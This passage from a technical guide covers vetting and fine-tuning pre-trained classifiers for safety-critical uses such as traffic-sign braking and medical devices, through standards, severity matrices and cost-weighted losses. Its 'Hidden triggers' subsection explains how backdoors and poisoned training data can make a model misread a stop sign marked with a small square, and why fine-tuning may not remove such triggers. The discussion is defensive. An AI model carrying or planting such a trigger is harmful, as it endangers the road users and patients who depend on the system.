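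Open-source software raises similar problems. *OSS for Safety Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2026) lists Route 3S, ISO 26262 qualification and PAS 8926 among the routes open-source projects use, and points out that a company has less influence over volunteer maintainers than over an ordinary supplier. A carmaker that downloads a model's weights likewise can't require the uploader to answer questions about how the model was trained.

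The *Component Classification Guideline* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source vehicle software project, turns the classification into a working procedure. It rates a component's process and complexity from 1 (good) to 3 (bad). The process rating depends on whether requirements, design specifications and passing tests exist. For Rust code, the complexity rating depends on counts of lines of code, public interfaces and function parameters, among other things. Based on the two ratings, the component can be qualified, may be qualified with extra effort, or must not be used in a safety context. Only a component rated 3 on both scales is ruled out.

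This procedure would be too lenient on a neural network if applied without changes. The code that runs a classifier can be short, with one input and one output, so a network with millions of weights could get the best rating for complexity. It would then avoid rejection even with no record of its development. A team that uses the procedure should either measure complexity in a way that takes the weights into account, or give every large network the worst complexity rating and decide based on the evidence about its training.

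### Unknown provenance in medical devices

IEC 62304, the standard for the life cycle of medical device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP). It covers software that was not made for the device or whose development records are inadequate. Manufacturers may use such software under controls, and a downloaded network seems to fit the category.

It is less clear whether a set of weights counts as software. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, notes that European guidance defines software as a set of instructions, which would make a model data. But it recommends treating both the model and the prediction library that runs it as software, because the result is the same whether it comes from explicit instructions or from instructions with parameters. On this reading, the library and the unmodified part of a pre-trained model are SOUP. The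 institute adds that this part of the model can't be tested in isolation. It also says that some of its clients neither mention nor validate the pre-trained models they use, which does not comply with IEC 62304.

The phrase "unmodified part" is a poor way to decide how much of a fine-tuned network is SOUP. If a manufacturer freezes the lower layers of an X-ray classifier and trains a new head, the frozen layers are clearly SOUP. If it instead trains all the layers but changes the weights only slightly, almost no weight is unmodified, yet most of what the network computes may still come from the earlier training. It would be safer to treat the whole source model as SOUP in both cases.

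#### The Dundalk study

St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* that even this would not be enough. They point out that current standards require no more control of a pre-trained model than of other SOUP, such as a programming interface or a development tool. A model brings risks that those items do not, including bias from its training data, tampering with that data, and loss of earlier abilities during further training. The researchers found no work under way at the international or European standards bodies on pre-trained models for healthcare.

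They are also wary of published accuracy figures. A score on a public leaderboard depends on the test data and settings, and developers can inflate it by testing against the same data repeatedly. Even a model for the right field may need a lot more work. One group that downloaded a Swedish clinical language model to find adverse drug events in patient records reached a score of about 0.8 out of 1 only after further fine-tuning and annotation.

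The paper reports its own poll on industry views of these models, taken in October 2025 among 44 people at a medical-device cybersecurity conference in Boston. Thirty per cent said they used pre-trained models in product development, 61 per cent said they did not, and 9 per cent were unsure. When asked what such a model was, 34 per cent chose SOUP, 43 per cent an AI component and 14 per cent an integrated software item. The paper describes this split as a lack of clarity, but it is partly a result of the question, since a downloaded network can be both an AI component and SOUP. The poll is also very small, and the paper calls it only an early indicator.

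Their main contribution is a checklist for manufacturers and regulators. It covers what the supplier has documented about the architecture, original task, amount and quality of training data, source of the labels and training settings. It also includes tests of the model, such as repeating identical inputs, using images with natural noise, including clearly wrong samples, and comparing results between groups of patients. If the source data are unavailable, the authors recommend that the manufacturer verify and validate the model under worst-case assumptions. The checklist sets no pass marks, so two manufacturers could give the same answers and reach different decisions.

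#### China's standard for pre-trained models

The Chinese standard YY/T 1833.5-2024, *Artificial intelligence medical device* (State Drug Administration, 2024), sets general quality requirements for pre-trained models in medical devices and methods for evaluating them. St John Lynch and colleagues used it to complete their checklist. The standard came out on 29 September 2024 and took effect on 15 October 2025. It is recommended, so it is not mandatory by itself.

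The standard's three main clauses cover the model's documentation, its quality characteristics and the evaluation of conformity. The standard does not cover how the supplier developed the model. Its drafters say this is because a pre-trained model is not itself a medical device and because rules on development could hold back a fast-changing technology. They also acknowledge that the technical details and quality control of these models are often not fully known. *Interpretation of the Sectoral Standard Artificial Intelligence Medical Device*, a Chinese journal commentary, predicts that the standard will help manufacturers reject poor models during selection.

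This approach suits a buyer who can test a model but can't audit its maker. The evaluation applies to one version at one time, and any later version falls under the rules for changes to medical devices. Fine-tuning produces a new version, so a good evaluation of the source model supports choosing it as a starting point but can't replace an evaluation of the adapted model.

### EASA's objectives for reused models

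Aviation has the most specific guidance on this decision. In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA sets three objectives for reusing trained models. The first, RU-01, calls for an impact assessment before the applicant incorporates the model. The assessment should consider:

- whether the intended behaviours of the models are aligned and compatible
- whether their operational design domains, the conditions for which each was designed, are aligned and compatible
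- whether the reused model's performance is compatible with the requirements of the new application
- whether adequate technical documentation is available, for example documentation equivalent to what the required assurance level demands
- whether licences or other legal restrictions limit its use, particularly for off-the-shelf models
- what development level the new application requires

Objective RU-02 calls for a functional analysis of an off-the-shelf model to confirm that it is adequate for the requirements and architecture of the component it will become part of. Under RU-03, the applicant should analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. EASA applies both objectives to the model used as the basis for transfer learning, so they cover a model that a developer intends to fine-tune.

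An applicant who fine-tunes a model can rely less on the supplier's work than one who uses it unchanged. For an unmodified off-the-shelf model, the applicant needs only its own test dataset and can meet several of the training objectives through the supplier's documentation, though those objectives apply in full if the documentation is insufficient. For transfer learning, EASA applies all fifteen learning objectives and nearly all the data objectives, because the applicant does some of the training. EASA also asks for particular attention to the source model's documentation, version and quality assurance.

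When a component moves to a higher development level, EASA allows reverse engineering to fill gaps in the old records. This works for ordinary code because an engineer can read a program and reconstruct its design. However, nobody can reconstruct a full training set from a model's weights. The Johner Institute mentions a study in which attackers extracted some training data from large models, but a developer could not tell from scattered fragments which weather conditions or sign types were missing from the full set.

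#### Classes that will not be used

A classifier's unused functions include the classes that the new system does not need. The map-maker's network has 313 sign classes, and a braking function might need 30. Deactivating the rest by deleting their logits can create a new hazard, because softmax then divides all the probability among the remaining classes.

Suppose the camera captures a "no entry" sign and the network outputs logits of 4 for "no entry", 3 for "priority road" and 0 for "stop". With all three classes active, the network correctly classifies the sign as "no entry" with a confidence of 0.72. If the developers have deleted the "no entry" class, the network classifies the same image as "priority road", a possibly dangerous mistake, with a confidence of exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(0)), or 0.95.

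A better solution is to keep the unneeded classes in the network and have ordinary code translate them all into "no relevant sign". The braking function then never receives those classes, but the network can still use them for signs that would otherwise be assigned to a relevant class. Developers who replace the head can get the same effect with a catch-all class if they train it on images of the signs they dropped. In both cases, they need to test the dropped signs as well as the 30 that matter.

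### Hazards inherited from the source model

#### Unsuitable and mislabelled data

St John Lynch and colleagues give the example of ResNet, an image network often used as a starting point for medical devices, which was trained on roughly 14 million general images. A person viewing one image per second without a break would need 162 days to see them all. Developers therefore rely on descriptions and samples of such data, which can easily miss a problem that affects one class in one kind of weather.

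A model's original training data can be correct but unsuitable for its new use. X-ray images differ greatly from everyday photographs in content and colour, and the Johner Institute says manufacturers often have to find the best starting model by trial and error. A sign classifier trained on daytime photographs could similarly perform poorly at night, because its lower layers may never have learned features that separate a dark sign from a dark background. A small set of new night images may not be enough to teach it those features.

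The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes mostly blur the boundary between classes. But if annotators consistently marked half-hidden stop signs as "other", the network learned to ignore them, which counts as correct under those labels. Fine-tuning can correct this only if the new dataset contains half-hidden stop signs with the correct label. Developers may not think to include them unless they have seen the original labelling rules or tested for the fault themselves.

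#### Overlap with the test data

Projects routinely keep their training and test data apart, but the source model may have been pre-trained on the test images. This is a real possibility when the pre-training and test data both come from public photographs. If half the test images were in the pre-training data and the network classifies all of those correctly, a true error rate of 2 per cent on new images would be measured as 1 per cent.

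Comparing the two datasets would show whether they overlap, but that requires access to the pre-training images. Without that access, the safest method is to take new photographs after the source model's release, since the model can't have trained on them. A new photograph may still show the same physical sign as an old one, so the team should also choose places that the earlier data are unlikely to cover.

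#### Hidden triggers

Someone may also have tampered with the source model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a network to behave normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. An attacker without access to the finished model can achieve the same effect by altering examples in a public dataset. The Johner Institute describes research in which changes to training images that were invisible to people led to wrong classifications, and other research in which a chosen keyword controlled how a model classified a text.

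There is little reason to expect fine-tuning to remove a trigger. Suppose the source model learned from altered images that a stop sign with a small coloured square on it is a speed-limit sign. The carmaker's own images contain no such squares. Training with cross-entropy changes the weights only to improve the answers on those images, so it does not specifically discourage the response to the square. Frozen layers will detect the square exactly as before. A new head may happen to ignore that signal or connect it to some other class, and training all the layers could weaken the response by accident. Ordinary tests would not show which of these had happened, because the test images contain no squares either.

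It is harder to say how often triggers survive fine-tuning in practice. St John Lynch and colleagues name backdoors and data poisoning as typical risks of open-source models and call for a poisoning check, while accepting that nobody can inspect all the data. They report no survival rate, and a rate measured on one network and one trigger would be a poor guide to whether an attacker's next trigger would survive. A developer should not claim that fine-tuning has cleaned a suspect model. The stronger protections come before fine-tuning, and include obtaining the weights directly from a known supplier, checking that the file has not changed since, and avoiding models whose history nobody can explain.

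### Accept, add evidence or retrain

A team can combine the questions in EASA's impact assessment with three outcomes like those of Eclipse S-CORE. The table applies these questions and outcomes to a source model for fine-tuning. "Retrain" means training a new network on data the team controls, or starting again from a better-documented source model.

| Question | Accept | Accept with added evidence | Retrain |
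|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the weights come from? | A known supplier identifies the version and provides full training records | The supplier and version are certain, but the records have gaps | Nobody can establish who trained the weights or whether someone altered them |
| What were the training data? | The team can inspect the images and labels, and they suit the new use | The team has a description and tests the likely weaknesses itself | The data have a serious fault in a safety-relevant class that new images cannot correct |
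| Does the input domain match? | The old domain covers the new one | New training and test images cover the differences | The source model offers no benefit over a network trained only on the team's data |
| Are the test images new to the model? | Records show no overlap | The team collects images after the model's release | The team cannot obtain independent images except by holding back some of its own from a new training run |
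| What happens to unused classes? | There are none | The team isolates their outputs and tests the dropped signs | Their effects on the needed classes cannot be controlled |

The least favourable answer decides the outcome. For instance, good test results should not outweigh an unknown origin, because a hidden trigger would not change those results. Full acceptance will be rare and is most likely when a company reuses a model it trained itself. Even full acceptance settles only the choice of starting point, so the adapted model still needs its own data, tests and safety argument.

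Higher integrity levels should require more added evidence. If the team can't provide enough to use the classifier for braking, it may still be able to give the classifier a less critical role and leave the safety function to an independent component.

Training a new network from scratch can also reduce safety. A carmaker with few pictures of rare signs could reject a well-trained model because its records are missing, and end up with a fully documented network that misreads more stop signs. However, the Johner Institute notes that smaller, specially trained networks often perform at least as well as large pre-trained ones. The team can test this by training a second network from scratch on its own images and comparing its errors with those of the fine-tuned model. If the new network makes as few dangerous mistakes or fewer, the team has little reason to accept the uncertainty that comes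 with the old weights.

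## Deciding which misclassifications are dangerous

After accepting a source model, a team must decide which of its errors matter most, because many confusions between traffic signs do no harm. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that only one type of misclassification may be dangerous. The team therefore uses its hazard analysis to fill in a severity matrix, where C(y, k) is how severe it is to predict class k when the true class is y.

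*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes a three-class matrix of this kind for traffic scenes. One class, "background", means that there is no object, and the matrix uses plus signs instead of numbers.

| True class | Read as pedestrian | Read as vehicle | Read as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
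| Background | + | + | correct |

Misclassifying a pedestrian as background gets the highest penalty because pedestrians are unprotected and a car does not brake for background. If the classifier labels the pedestrian as a vehicle instead, the car still detects an object. The penalty matrix is not symmetric, since misclassifying background as a pedestrian gets only one plus.

### Tracing each confusion to the car's behaviour

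*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for a safety assessment that states, as concrete failure conditions, how the learned component's output contributes to each hazard. For example, "the classifier reads a stop sign as a priority-road sign until the car is too close to stop" is concrete enough to analyse, whereas "the classifier is inaccurate" is too vague.

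Engineers can identify dangerous misclassifications with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they ask what would happen if each item of data passing between parts of a system were wrong or missing. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a HAZOP for an autonomous underwater vehicle. If a misclassification sends a wrong value to path planning, the vehicle may navigate erratically, come too close to the structures it is inspecting, or hit them. The engineers then drew fault trees, which show the combinations of events that lead to each hazard.

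For the braking function, the same exercise might give these results:

- The classifier reads a stop sign as another sign. The car does not brake and may enter the junction in front of crossing traffic.
- It reads a 30 km/h limit as 80. The car enters a village far too fast.
- It reads some other sign as a stop sign. The car brakes when nobody expects it, and the car behind may hit it.
- It reads a parking sign as a hotel sign. The car does nothing in either case.

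The source model's confusion matrix counts how often the model predicts each class for each true class, so it shows which errors the model already makes. The team should also analyse confusions with a count of zero, because fine-tuning can introduce new ones. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, calls for evidence that the list of hazardous misperceptions includes every one the component could produce in a given situation.

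A classifier can also fail dangerously by repeatedly changing its classification of the same object. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The investigators' report, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), found that the system sensed her nearly six seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it could not predict her path. A matrix of class pairs that scores one image at a time does not capture these changes, so a team has to treat unstable classification as a separate hazard.

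### Merging and dropping classes

The map-maker's 313 sign classes and its catch-all class allow 314 × 313 = 98,282 different confusions, too many to analyse one by one. If the braking function needs only 30 signs and treats everything else as "no relevant sign", 930 remain. Merging signs that require the same response reduces the number further, to 20 if there are five different responses. Ordinary code can do both steps on the network's output.

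In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) took the objects named in German traffic law, except the different types of sign, and merged those that place the same legal requirements on the car. This produced 39 categories. They added six more to reflect differences in how likely or severe a collision would be, for instance by separating obstacles that could injure someone from those that could not. Most confusions between the legal categories would make the car break a rule, and the researchers considered these errors critical. Breaking a rule does not always cause harm, so a team would still have to grade the errors that remain after merging by how much harm they could cause.

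Whether two classes can be merged depends on what the system can do in response to them. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) worked with a classifier for seven skin conditions. When the only choices were to remove a lesion or leave it, they combined melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and a precancerous condition into one malignant class. Once they added local treatment as an option, they had to separate the classes again, because local treatment is the best choice for the precancerous condition but not for melanoma. Similarly, a carmaker could merge all speed limits into one class for a function that only reminds the driver to check the speed, but not for one that slows the car.

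### Filling in the severity matrix

Safety standards already grade severity. The consultancy Kugler Maag describes the four levels of injury in ISO 26262, S0 to S3, and Delseny and colleagues give the aviation scale, which runs from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. These scales rank outcomes but do not measure how much worse one is than another, so a team that wants to compare models by the average harm their errors cause has to choose a number for each outcome.

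Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, graded every confusion between German traffic signs as 0 (no safety risk), 1 (minor effects) or 2 (possible serious accident). They gave these levels scores of 0, 1 and 10, so one severe error counts as much as ten minor ones.

The following costs for the braking function are invented. They assume that the function can slow the car but not speed it up, and that it uses the limit stored in the car's map when the camera reads no speed-limit sign.

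| True sign | Read as stop | Read as limit 30 | Read as limit 80 | Read as other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Limit 30 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Limit 80 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A 30 sign read as "other" has a cost of only 1 because the map still supplies the limit. Without the map, the car would enter the village as fast as if the classifier had read 80, and the cost should rise to 50. A change elsewhere in the car can therefore make the matrix out of date even if the classifier stays the same. For the same reason, a team can't copy a matrix from another project. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a misread date, which matters moderately in a search index but can be critical when it determines a filing deadline.

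A cost matrix can also include an entry for declining to classify, as *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* suggests. That entry's value depends on what the car does when the classifier gives no classification.

### Expected cost

The expected cost of a classifier is the mean of C(y, ŷ) over the test images, where y is the true class and ŷ the predicted one:

EC = (1/N) Σᵢ C(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out that the ordinary error rate is a special case of a weighted error rate, with every error given a weight of 1. Someone who compares classifiers by accuracy has therefore chosen a severity matrix that treats missing a stop sign and confusing a parking sign with a hotel sign as equally severe.

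Suppose the carmaker tests two fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 images, including 1,000 of stop signs and 1,000 of signs for a speed limit of 30. Neither model classifies any other sign as a stop sign.

| Error | Cost of each | Model A: errors | Model A: total cost | Model B: errors | Model B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop read as another sign | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 4 | 400 |
| Limit 30 read as 80 | 50 | 10 | 500 | 2 | 100 |
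| Remaining errors | 1 | 170 | 170 | 244 | 244 |
| All errors | | 200 | 2,670 | 250 | 744 |
| Cost per image | | | 0.267 | | 0.074 |

Model A is right 98.0 per cent of the time and model B 97.5 per cent, but given the harm assigned to each type of error, model B is safer because its expected harm is less than a third of model A's.

Gao and colleagues found a much smaller difference of this kind between real classifiers. They combined three networks by weighted voting and compared ways of choosing the weights. The most accurate combination was right on 98.50 per cent of the test images and made 13 severe errors. Another was right on 98.40 per cent and made 11. By their scoring, the average cost was 0.027 for the more accurate system and 0.021 for the other. A difference of two severe errors could easily be due to chance, but the result shows that accuracy and average cost can rank real systems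 differently.

The cost also depends on how often each sign appears, which is where exposure comes in. Test sets often contain extra examples of rare but important signs, so the frequencies in the test may differ from those on the road. Ferrer writes the same average as

EC = Σ C(y, k) · P(y) · R(k | y)

where P(y) is the frequency of class y, R(k | y) is the share of that class that the model reads as k, and the sum covers all pairs of classes. A team can measure R on its test images and replace P with the frequency it expects in use. Stop signs make up 10 per cent of the images in the example. If they make up only 2 per cent of signs on the road, model A's missed stop signs contribute 100 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 to the expected cost instead of 0.2. Because P already accounts for exposure, the team should leave it out of C. Otherwise it would discount rare signs twice.

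Ferrer also recommends comparing the result with that of a system that always gives the same answer. In this test, the best such system always answers "stop" and has a cost of 9 per image. A classifier with a higher cost would be worse than ignoring the camera and always answering "stop".

### A limit for each dangerous confusion

A low average cost can hide an unacceptable error rate. Suppose a model C never misses a stop sign, misreads 12 of the 1,000 speed-limit-30 signs as 80, and makes 100 minor errors. Its expected cost is (600 + 100) / 10,000 = 0.070, slightly lower than model B's, but it misreads six times as many of the speed-limit-30 signs. The financial-document study calls such averages compensatory, because good results on unimportant items can make up for a critical error. It recommends reporting critical errors separately and setting hard limits that a system must meet whatever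 its average. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) also separately reports the share of near misses and collisions that its model detects.

If the carmaker allows at most 0.5 per cent for each of the two dangerous confusions, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Expected cost | Stop signs missed | Limit 30 read as 80 | Within both limits? |
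|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.267 | 2.0% | 1.0% | No |
| B | 0.074 | 0.4% | 0.2% | Yes |
| C | 0.070 | 0% | 1.2% | No |

The limits should come from the risk allowed for the whole car. According to AMLAS, developers can base that risk on an existing system's performance, on standards, or on the views of experts and users. They then have to convert it into an error rate for the classifier. Suppose the carmaker accepts one unintended drive past a stop sign per million kilometres. If the car meets a stop sign every 50 kilometres, it passes 20,000 in that distance. If the driver would fail to step in at one sign in 100, only 200 signs depend on the classifier alone, so it may miss one in 200, or 0.5 per cent.

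This calculation assumes that the driver and the classifier fail independently. Low sun can make both fail at once, and the limit would then have to be stricter. The calculation also counts approaches to a sign, whereas the test counts images. A car takes many pictures on one approach, but if a sign is half-covered in snow, the classifier may misclassify it in all of them, so the team can't assume that a later picture will correct the mistake.

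Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, present a method that minimises a weighted sum of the error rates for all classes while keeping the rates for chosen classes below set limits. They also describe how to extend it to limit specific confusions, such as reading a 30 speed limit sign as 80. A team using the method specifies how often a stop sign may be missed, and does not have to decide how many minor errors would be as bad as one miss. The guarantees are approximate and depend on having enough data, so the resulting classifier still needs testing against the limits.

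### How far the result depends on the costs

The numbers in a severity matrix are judgements, and published matrices differ. Cheng and colleagues give the lowest penalty to wrongly predicting a pedestrian, but Gao and colleagues give their highest severity grade to misreading a speed-limit sign as "stop". They also give a severity of 0 to misreading a stop sign as "go right", which is hard to defend if the car then turns without stopping. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes its costs for traffic signs as user-specific and bases them on estimated fines and vehicle damage, which do not measure injuries.

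Asking several experts makes the judgement depend less on one person's views. In part of their skin-cancer study, Barata and colleagues collected values from ten dermatologists and used the medians. They acknowledge that they did not ask patients, who bear the consequences. A carmaker could have a similar blind spot if it consulted only its own engineers and not, for example, people who study pedestrian injuries.

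To find out whether the disagreement matters, the team runs a sensitivity analysis, varying the costs and checking whether it would still choose the same model. In the example, model B has a lower cost than model A as long as each dangerous error costs more than about three times as much as a minor one, so experts who disagree over whether a missed stop sign should cost 50 or 200 would still choose model B. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which evaluates AI advice on cancer treatment, changed each weight in its safety score by 0.05 and found that the ranking of the systems stayed the same. That is a fairly mild test, since its largest weight was 0.30. The choice between models B and C is less stable. If the cost of reading a 30 sign as 80 rises from 50 to 60, model B has a lower cost than model C, so the separate limits are a better basis for that choice.

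#### Severity changes with the situation

Assigning a single penalty to each type of misclassification ignores where the car is and how fast it is going. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* that the importance of a missed object depends on its speed, direction, distance and size, and on the damage a collision could cause. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) consider missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car worse than missing one in a distant crowd. They calculate that an automatic emergency brake needs 22 metres at 30 km/h, and separately evaluate the detection of clearly visible pedestrians within that distance.

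*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) examines how speed affects a simulated car that must stop beside a pedestrian. With the classifier's error rates held fixed, the calculated probability that the car would stop in the right place generally fell as its maximum speed rose, because a faster car has fewer chances to recover from a misclassification.

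A team can deal with this by using separate matrices and limits for different situations, such as town streets and motorways, or signs near the braking distance and signs further away. Each situation then needs enough test images of its own, so it makes sense to separate only those whose consequences differ substantially. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores each missed or false object by the avoidance effort it causes. This captures more of the context but requires recorded or simulated traffic around the car, which a set of cut-out sign images does not contain.

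#### False alarms can also cause harm

A classifier could avoid missing any stop signs by reading every sign as "stop", but the car would brake at every sign. Feifel and colleagues consider false pedestrian detections most disruptive when they appear at random, away from any real pedestrians. In the simulation by Badithela and colleagues, a classifier that recognised more pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for them, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there.

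Medicine has the same problem. Barata and colleagues simulated decisions for 524 patients with 7,375 skin lesions, 55 of which were early melanomas. With the median of the experts' thresholds for removing a lesion, the system would have removed 14 of the melanomas, and 13 patients would have lost more than three harmless lesions. With the lowest threshold any expert chose, it would have removed 27 melanomas, but 98 patients would have lost more than three harmless lesions.

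False alarms therefore need their own penalties and limits. In the traffic-sign example, model B's total penalty would reach model A's only if at least 214 of its 244 minor errors were false stops, with a penalty of 10 each. On a busy motorway, where sudden braking could cause a pile-up, the carmaker might set the penalty at 100, and 20 false stops would then be enough to make model B worse.

It may be impossible to meet strict limits on both missed signs and false stops. The algorithms of Tian and Feng can report that no classifier satisfies all the limits, although this too is reliable only with enough data. The carmaker would then need better images, a different model, or a braking function that depends less on the camera. If the carmaker instead relaxed a limit just because the classifier couldn't meet it, the limit would no longer be based on the hazard analysis.

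## Fine-tuning to reduce dangerous misclassifications

If the source model makes a dangerous confusion more often than the limit allows, the team can try to reduce the error rate by fine-tuning. It collects images of situations where the errors happen, decides which layers to train, and replaces ordinary cross-entropy with a loss that uses the severity matrix. In the experiments that counted dangerous errors, such losses usually removed between a fifth and nine tenths of them, but often increased false alarms or lowered accuracy. Most of these experiments started from networks trained on everyday photographs, and only a few continued training a model that had already been trained for the task.

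### Choosing the data

A confusion matrix shows how often the source model reads a speed limit of 30 as 80, but not why. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) looked for causes using heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the network's output. They grouped misclassified images with similar heatmaps and used the groups to choose new training images. On networks from the automotive industry, they found all the distinct causes of error this way. For the sign classifier, one group might contain signs with snow over the "3" and another might contain signs in low sun. The carmaker would then collect more images of both.

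The new images should include cases close to the boundary between classes. *InGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that detects pornographic, violent and copyright-protected content in the output of image generators. Its developers trained it on borderline pictures, such as mild violence, as well as clear cases, and sampled the categories so that the many harmless pictures did not dominate. They also kept all variants of a source image together, in either the training set or the test set. A car takes many pictures of a sign as it approaches, so the carmaker should likewise keep all pictures of the same physical sign in one set.

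Images of known failures need their own set, separate from the test set. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), researchers corrected a classifier that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. They divided 10,186 images from the Japanese company Fujitsu into training, validation, repair and test sets, and used the repair set to represent failures discovered during operation. If the carmaker fine-tuned on the failures it found in its test set, it could no longer use that set to check whether the correction works on new signs.

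Training only on the failures is risky because the network can forget what it learned earlier. *SpecRepair* (2021), which corrects networks that violate a written specification, keeps the ordinary training objective in the loss. It reports that this preserves accuracy better than methods that keep the weight changes small but ignore the original training data. A carmaker that doesn't have the map-maker's images can at least train on its own pictures of every sign class, not only the signs that the classifier misreads.

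Wrong labels do more damage under a severity-based loss. Suppose an annotator labels an 80 sign as 30 and the network correctly reads it as 80. If that confusion has a weight of 50, training penalizes the correct answer 50 times as heavily as usual. *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images* (Galdran, Dolz and colleagues, 2020) lowers the penalties where labels are likely to be wrong, because specialists gave the correct grade to only about half of the images with mild disease in the data it used. For a dangerous confusion between traffic signs, having a second person check the labels would be better, because a lower penalty also reduces the pressure to avoid the dangerous error.

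### Choosing the layers

The team can train the output layer alone, add small adapters to the frozen network, or train all the weights. The weight counts below are for a classifier with 30 relevant signs and one class for everything else.

| What the team trains | Number of weights | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer of a ResNet-50 | About 63,500 | How the network combines its existing features |
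| Low-rank adapter on one 768 × 768 layer of a vision transformer | 12,288 at rank 8, against 589,824 in the layer | The layer's features, within a restricted set of changes |
| All layers of a ResNet-50 | About 23.6 million | Every feature and every decision |

A low-rank adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. The team can recover the source model exactly by removing the adapter, but while the adapter is in place, it can affect the output for any image, just as full fine-tuning can.

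Training only the output layer works if the frozen features already separate the signs. If the lower layers of the map-maker's network respond the same way to a snow-covered "30" and a snow-covered "80", no output layer can tell the two apart. *InGuard* trained its whole network for this reason. Earlier training had given the network features suited to the type of data, but not features that distinguish safe content from unsafe.

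*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) compares frozen and fully trained networks. It gives each image its own cost, depending on how clear-cut its label is, and measures the share of the total possible cost that a two-class classifier incurs. On pictures of turkeys with and without injuries, a ResNet-50 with frozen features and a new linear classifier incurred 4.2 per cent. Weighting the training images by their cost reduced this to 3.6 per cent, but training all the layers with unweighted cross-entropy reduced it to 2.3 per cent.

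On pictures of wild and cultivated plants, weighting raised the cost from 10.4 to 11.1 per cent with frozen features, but lowered it from 9.3 to 8.8 per cent with all layers trainable. Kang and Mussmann suggest that full training lets the network learn features that predict which images are costly. They assign costs to single images rather than to pairs of classes, and an AI model supplied the plant labels, so the result provides little evidence of how much a severity matrix would help. It does suggest that a team should try a loss on more layers before rejecting it because of a poor result with frozen features.

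Freezing layers makes it easier to identify what changed and can also help with formal guarantees. For example, *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) certifies updates to a hate-speech classifier built on frozen features. It is reasonable to train the output layer first, and move on to adapters or the whole network only if the classifier still exceeds its limits.

### Two ways to put severity into the loss

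In 2018, Cheng and colleagues suggested building their penalties for traffic scenes into the loss. There are two simple ways to do this, which use the same severity matrix but affect the network differently.

#### Severity-scaled cross-entropy

One option is to multiply the cross-entropy of each image by a weight that depends on the true class y and the class ŷ that the network currently predicts:

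L = M(y, ŷ) · (−ln p_y)

M is 1 for a correct classification and larger for a dangerous mistake. Ordinary class weighting would instead give every 30 sign the same weight, whether the network classified it as an 80 sign or a parking sign.

To see what the loss does, one needs its gradient, which states how fast the loss rises as each logit rises. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, so a negative gradient raises a logit and a positive one lowers it. Since ln p_y = z_y − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), the gradient for the logit of class j is

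∂L/∂zⱼ = M(y, ŷ) · (pⱼ − eⱼ)

where eⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. M stays constant until the predicted class changes, so it has no gradient of its own. The loss raises the true class and lowers each wrong class in proportion to its probability. It makes the correction larger, but does not direct it at the dangerous class.

#### Expected cost

The other option is to minimise the cost that the network's probabilities imply for the image:

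E = Σₖ C(y, k) · pₖ

Changing one logit changes all the softmax probabilities, because they have to add up to one. The derivative of pₖ with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) if k = j and −pₖpⱼ otherwise. Adding up the terms gives

∂E/∂zⱼ = pⱼ · (C(y, j) − E)

Training lowers the score of any class whose penalty is above the current average E and raises the scores of those below it. This loss singles out the dangerous class, but every term contains the factor pⱼ, so the updates become very small when the network is confidently wrong.

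#### One sign, three situations

Suppose the camera captures a 30 speed limit sign. The costs come from the carmaker's severity matrix, and M has the same values for wrong answers. The table gives the gradients for three sets of probabilities.

| | Limit 30 (true) | Limit 80 | Stop | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Unsure and wrong: probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
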